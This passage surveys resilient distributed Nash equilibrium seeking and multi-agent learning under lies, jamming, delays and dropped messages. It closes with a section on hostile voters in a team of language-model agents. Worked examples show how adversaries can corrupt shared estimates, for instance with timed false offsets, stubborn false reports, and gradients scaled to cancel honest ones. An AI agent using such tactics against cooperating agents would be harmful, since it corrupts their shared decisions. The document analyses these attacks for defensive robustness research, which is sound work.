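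$$v_{ij}^t=v_{ij}^{t-1}+\xi\Big[\sum_{k\in N_i}\big(v_{kj}^{t-\tau}-v_{ij}^{t-\tau}\big)+\alpha_{ij}\big(x_j^{t-\tau}-v_{ij}^{t-\tau}\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if the two players share a link and 0 otherwise. In one simulation, four players formed a ring and a fifth, in the centre, had a link to each of them. With a learning rate $\xi$ of 0.08, the players reached the equilibrium with a delay of 3, but their actions diverged with a delay of 4.

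A short calculation explains the change. Suppose the four outer players' estimates of the central player's action are alternately 1 too high and 1 too low around the ring. For an outer player whose estimate is 1 too high, both ring neighbours' estimates are 2 lower than its own. The central player's action and its stored estimate of that action are both 1 lower. These four differences add up to 6, so the outer player corrects 48 per cent of its error per round. If its information is old, it overshoots, as gradient descent does with stale gradients.

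Both follow the same equation, so the pattern dies out only if

$$6\xi<2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2\tau-1)}\right)$$

| Delay $\tau$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate above which the pattern grows | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.058 |

The rate of 0.08 lies between the limits for delays of 3 and 4. For a delay of 1, the formula gives one third, the same limit Jiang and colleagues found numerically. Their general proof guarantees convergence on this network only for rates below 0.2.

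Jiang and colleagues assume that everyone is honest, but the same equation can show what delay adds to an attack. Suppose the central player overstates its action to two opposite outer players and understates it to the other two by the same offset. With a learning rate of 0.08, an offset of 10 causes the following alternating error in the outer players' estimates.

| False offset | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
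|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 10 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Random, standard deviation 10 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.95 |
| Wave of height 10 with the most harmful timing | 1.67 | 2.22 | 7.18 |

The middle row gives the standard deviation of the error, and the other rows give its peak. Without the attack, the error disappears at all three delays, so any increase along a row comes from the interaction between delay and attack. A constant lie is equally harmful at every delay, because the overshooting dies out and leaves only the error from the lie itself. Random lies are about twice as harmful with a delay of 3 as with a delay of 1, because each one sets off new overshooting. An attacker who reverses its lie in time with the overshooting, about once every five or six rounds, more than quadruples the damage.

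### Checking reports against observations

Gadjov and Pavel protect players by giving them a second source of information. The communication graph shows who sends reports to whom, and these reports may be false. The observation graph shows whose actions each player can see for itself, and the method assumes that nobody can tamper with these observations. If an honest player has at most $D$ adversarial neighbours, one round works as follows:

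1. Each player sends its estimates of all actions to its neighbours.
2. For every action it can see, it uses the true value.
3. For every other action, it combines the reports with its own estimate by the MSR rule from resilient consensus, discarding up to $D$ on either side.
4. It takes a gradient step to reduce its own cost.

Each honest player needs at least $2D+1$ neighbours who send it reports. The method also requires every player to be $(2D+1)$-information robust. Player $m$ meets this condition if, for every group $S$ that contains $m$ and everyone who can see $m$ but leaves out at least one player, some player outside $S$ receives reports from at least $2D+1$ members of $S$. News of $m$'s action can then reach everyone even if each player ignores $2D$ of its neighbours. If $D$ is 1 and some players can't see $m$, at least two players besides $m$ must be able to see it.

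Under these conditions and with small enough steps, the players reach the exact Nash equilibrium if it is unique and their gradients point towards it strongly enough. Robust training of a shared model can't generally reach an exact solution when agents have different data, because a false target may look just like an honest agent's unusual one. In a game, a player only needs to know what the other players are doing, which someone can observe, and not whether their goals are genuine.

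The guarantee also assumes that adversaries, who may lie about anything, choose their own actions by the same gradient steps and base them on truthful information. Gadjov and Pavel argue that a selfish liar would protect itself from other liars. The assumption fits firm 1 in the market, which lies about its output and then produces the amount that suits it best, but not a saboteur who acts against its own interests.

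The proof also requires very small steps. For six players who give every report they keep a weight of at least a quarter, the step size must be around $5\times10^{-13}$, even in a game with the most favourable constants. Gadjov and Pavel acknowledge that this limit is very conservative and use a step of 1/40 in their simulation.

The theory treats random and constant signals, deliberate lies, altered messages, jamming and dropped messages all as adversarial faults. A player with seven neighbours can tolerate three such faults, so if two honest messages are missing, the theory allows for only one liar. This limit is stricter than necessary, because the player knows which messages are missing, and if two of the five that arrive are false, the other three still outnumber them.

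In the simulation, 96 robots moved into formation while some of them added random noise to their reports. The robots reached the equilibrium. Gadjov and Pavel didn't simulate dropped or delayed messages, or lies designed to benefit the liar, so the simulation doesn't show whether imperfect communication makes an attack worse.

Truthful observation is most realistic for physical actions. A drone can measure the positions of nearby drones with its own sensors, although someone may deceive those sensors. Firms can sometimes observe a competitor's deliveries, but rarely its plans. Agents that train a model over the internet can't see each other's data or calculations, and would have to recompute some of the work to check it. The robots in the simulation could see every agent that sent them messages, which isn't possible in many networks.

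### Jamming and delay together

Feng and Hu study jamming that can affect any of the links. They assume that at most $N_0+T/T_f$ attacks start in any period of length $T$, and that attacks take up at most $T_0+T/T_a$ of that period, where $N_0$, $T_f$, $T_0$ and $T_a$ are constants. If these limits are strict enough, the players still approach the equilibrium exponentially fast. In the market with six firms, Feng and Hu's method reached the equilibrium despite jamming, while an earlier method reached it only without jamming. Gadjov and Pavel object that Feng and Hu's method requires the players to be able to tell when a link is under attack.

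The limit on duration depends on how fast the players learn while links work and how fast they drift apart while links are jammed. Suppose the error shrinks by 10 per cent per second while links work and grows by 5 per cent per second while they are jammed. The players make progress overall if jamming takes up less than two thirds of the time. If delay makes them learn half as fast, that limit falls to one half. The number of attacks can matter too, because each interruption may cause a temporary setback.

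In *Robust Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games Under Attacks and Communication Delays* (2022), Wang, Sun and colleagues study network attacks and varying delays together. Their players have positions and velocities, like vehicles, and also face unknown disturbances. With limits on how often attacks occur and how long they last, they prove that the equilibrium is uniformly globally asymptotically stable, meaning that players converge to it from any starting point.

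This result shows that the players can tolerate attacks and delays together, but stability alone doesn't measure the interaction between them. If the players reach the equilibrium with or without delay, the attack does no lasting damage in either case. Delay could still make the attack more harmful by slowing convergence or by reducing the amount of jamming the players can withstand, as in the example above.

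Jamming also differs from random message loss in how long it lasts. *Robust Nash Equilibrium Seeking Based on Semi-Markov Switching Topologies* (Chen, Qin and Dang, 2025) models the chance that a link recovers as depending on how long it has been down, because a jammer has limited energy. The usual model gives a link the same chance of recovery at every moment.

Other work covers delay or false data. *Robust Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Subject to Communication Constraints* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) allows for delays that vary in unknown ways on networks whose links change. *Attack-Resilient Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Networked Games Under Unbounded FDI Attacks* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) allows for attackers who inject false data of any size. *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Graphic Game Subject to Stochastic Deception Attacks* (Yuan, Yuan and Xia) considers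 false data that appear at random times together with disturbances to the players' movements, and applies its method to spacecraft.

### Shared value estimates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Actor-critic methods divide this work between two parts of the agent. The critic estimates how much reward an action will lead to, and the actor makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate.

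In the consensus-based version, each agent sees only its own rewards, but the team wants to maximise the average reward of all its members. The agents therefore average their critics' estimates with those of their neighbours. In the simplest case, with immediate rewards only, agent $i$ updates its estimate $w_i$ of an action's value by

$$w_i\leftarrow\sum_jW_{ij}w_j+\eta\,(r_i-w_i)$$

where $r_i$ is its latest reward from that action and $W$ is the mixing matrix.

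An agent that never changes its report can control these estimates. Suppose three agents are all linked and use equal weights. Action X gives each honest agent a reward of 6, and action Y gives 4. The third agent always reports 0 for X and 10 for Y. With a learning rate of 0.1, the honest agents' estimates settle at about 1.4 for X and 8.6 for Y, so they choose the worse action. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta showed in 2021 that a single agent can use this method to lead a whole network to policies that serve the attacker's objective.

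Noisy rewards make this attack stronger. Agents need a low learning rate to average out the noise, but a low rate also gives their own rewards less weight against the false reports. With a rate of 0.01, the estimate for X falls to about 0.2. Without the attacker, it would average 6 at either rate.

Poisoned rewards do less damage than false reports. If the third agent is honest but an attacker changes its reward from 6 to 0, the team's average estimate falls from 6 to 4, because that reward has a third of the weight in the average. The attacker would need a much more extreme false reward to do as much damage as an agent that keeps sending false reports.

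The usual defence is to trim the reports before averaging them, as in resilient consensus. In a larger group, honest agents would discard the stubborn agent's report of 0 as long as their own estimates of X were all well above it. But trimming can also change the team's decision when everyone is honest. Suppose four agents all receive each other's reports, and each discards the highest report above its own and the lowest below it. X gives one agent 20 and the others 2, an average of 6.5, while Y gives everyone 4. The three agents who receive 2 discard the report of 20, value X at 2 and choose Y.

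### Byzantine-tolerant policy gradients

Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, avoid this problem by giving all agents the same task in identical environments. Each agent has its own copy of a policy with parameters $\theta$ and tries to increase its expected total reward $J(\theta)$. It estimates the gradient from trajectories, which are complete records of its actions in an attempt at the task:

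$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p(\tau\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\mathcal R(\tau)$ its total reward, with later rewards counting less, and $p(\tau\mid\theta)$ its probability under the policy. A gradient step therefore makes successful trajectories more likely. The agents exchange gradients and parameters but never the trajectories. One iteration of their serverless algorithm, DecByzPG, works as follows:

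1. A shared random number determines whether all agents collect a large or a small batch of trajectories.
2. Each agent estimates the gradient. With a small batch, it updates its previous estimate by variance reduction, and reweights the trajectories because its policy has changed.
3. All agents exchange their estimates, and each combines them with a robust rule and takes a gradient step.
4. The agents exchange their new policies over several rounds, each of which at least halves the largest distance between the policies of a large group of honest agents.

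The last step is necessary because a Byzantine agent can send each honest agent a different gradient, which would gradually make their policies diverge. DecByzPG tolerates attackers if they are less than a quarter of the agents, whereas the version with a trusted server tolerates any minority. The attackers may be different agents in each iteration, but they can't corrupt the parameters that an agent stores between iterations.

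Jordan and colleagues measure efficiency by sample complexity, the number of trajectories an agent needs to bring the average squared gradient down to $\epsilon^2$. For $K$ agents and a share $\delta$ of attackers, it is at most of the order

$$\frac{\delta^{3/2}}{\epsilon^4}+\frac{\delta^{1/2}}{K\epsilon^4}+\frac{\delta^{1/2}}{K^{1/2}\epsilon^3}+\frac1{K\epsilon^3}$$

With a trusted server, only the last two terms remain. The table ignores constants, so its figures are useful only for rough comparison.

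| Trajectories per agent | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 13 honest agents | 77 | 77,000 |
| 13 agents, 3 Byzantine, with a server | 210 | 210,000 |
| 13 agents, 3 Byzantine, no server | 1,700 | 15 million |

Experiments suggest that an agent can do better in a serverless group with three attackers than alone, although these bounds imply the opposite for an agent that needs a precise result. Jordan and colleagues trained 13 agents, 3 of them Byzantine, to balance a pole on a moving cart and to land a simulated spacecraft, and repeated each experiment ten times. In every case, DecByzPG learned faster than a single agent and almost as fast as 13 honest agents that simply averaged their gradients.

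On the easier task, plain averaging was hardly affected by Byzantine agents that chose random actions and honestly reported the resulting gradients, but the same attack defeated it on the spacecraft task. Jordan and colleagues also note that agents who average naively can often withstand noisy or reversed rewards in simple environments. If 3 of 13 agents reverse their rewards, and thereby their gradients, the average still points the right way and keeps 7/13 of its length. But if the three send false gradients directly, they can cancel the gradients of the other ten by each sending the honest average multiplied by −10/3. Attacks of this kind stopped plain averaging from learning to balance the pole.

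All these experiments used perfect communication. The theory assumes that messages arrive on time and counts any agent whose message is missing as Byzantine. With 13 agents, it allows three faults in total, whether from attacks or missing messages. If each honest agent has a 5 per cent chance of dropping out of an iteration, the number of faults can exceed this limit.

| Byzantine agents among 13 | Chance of exceeding the limit in one iteration |
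|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 40% |

In a group with attackers, the guarantee often fails because of dropouts that would rarely matter in an honest group. Training may still succeed in iterations where it fails, since an absent agent does less harm than a hostile one.

### Votes in a team of language models

Agents built on language models exchange text, which they can't sort and trim like numbers, but they can vote on an answer. Suppose an agent asks seven others a yes-or-no question and follows the majority, tossing a coin to break ties. Each honest agent is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In the runs with an attack, two of the seven always give the wrong answer. In the runs with message loss, each honest vote has a 30 per cent chance of being lost, while hostile votes always arrive. The agent then reaches the right answer with these probabilities:

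| | No attack | Attack | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes arrive | 96.7% | 73.7% | 23 points |
| 30% of honest votes lost | 92.5% | 54.6% | 38 points |

Message loss does only about 4 points of damage on its own, but it makes the attack 15 points more damaging. Real agents may do worse, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

The agent can reduce this danger by acting only when at least four votes agree, however many arrive. With both loss and attack, it would then be wrong 15 per cent of the time instead of 45 per cent. But it would be right only 27 per cent of the time, and it would have to ask again in the remaining 58 per cent.
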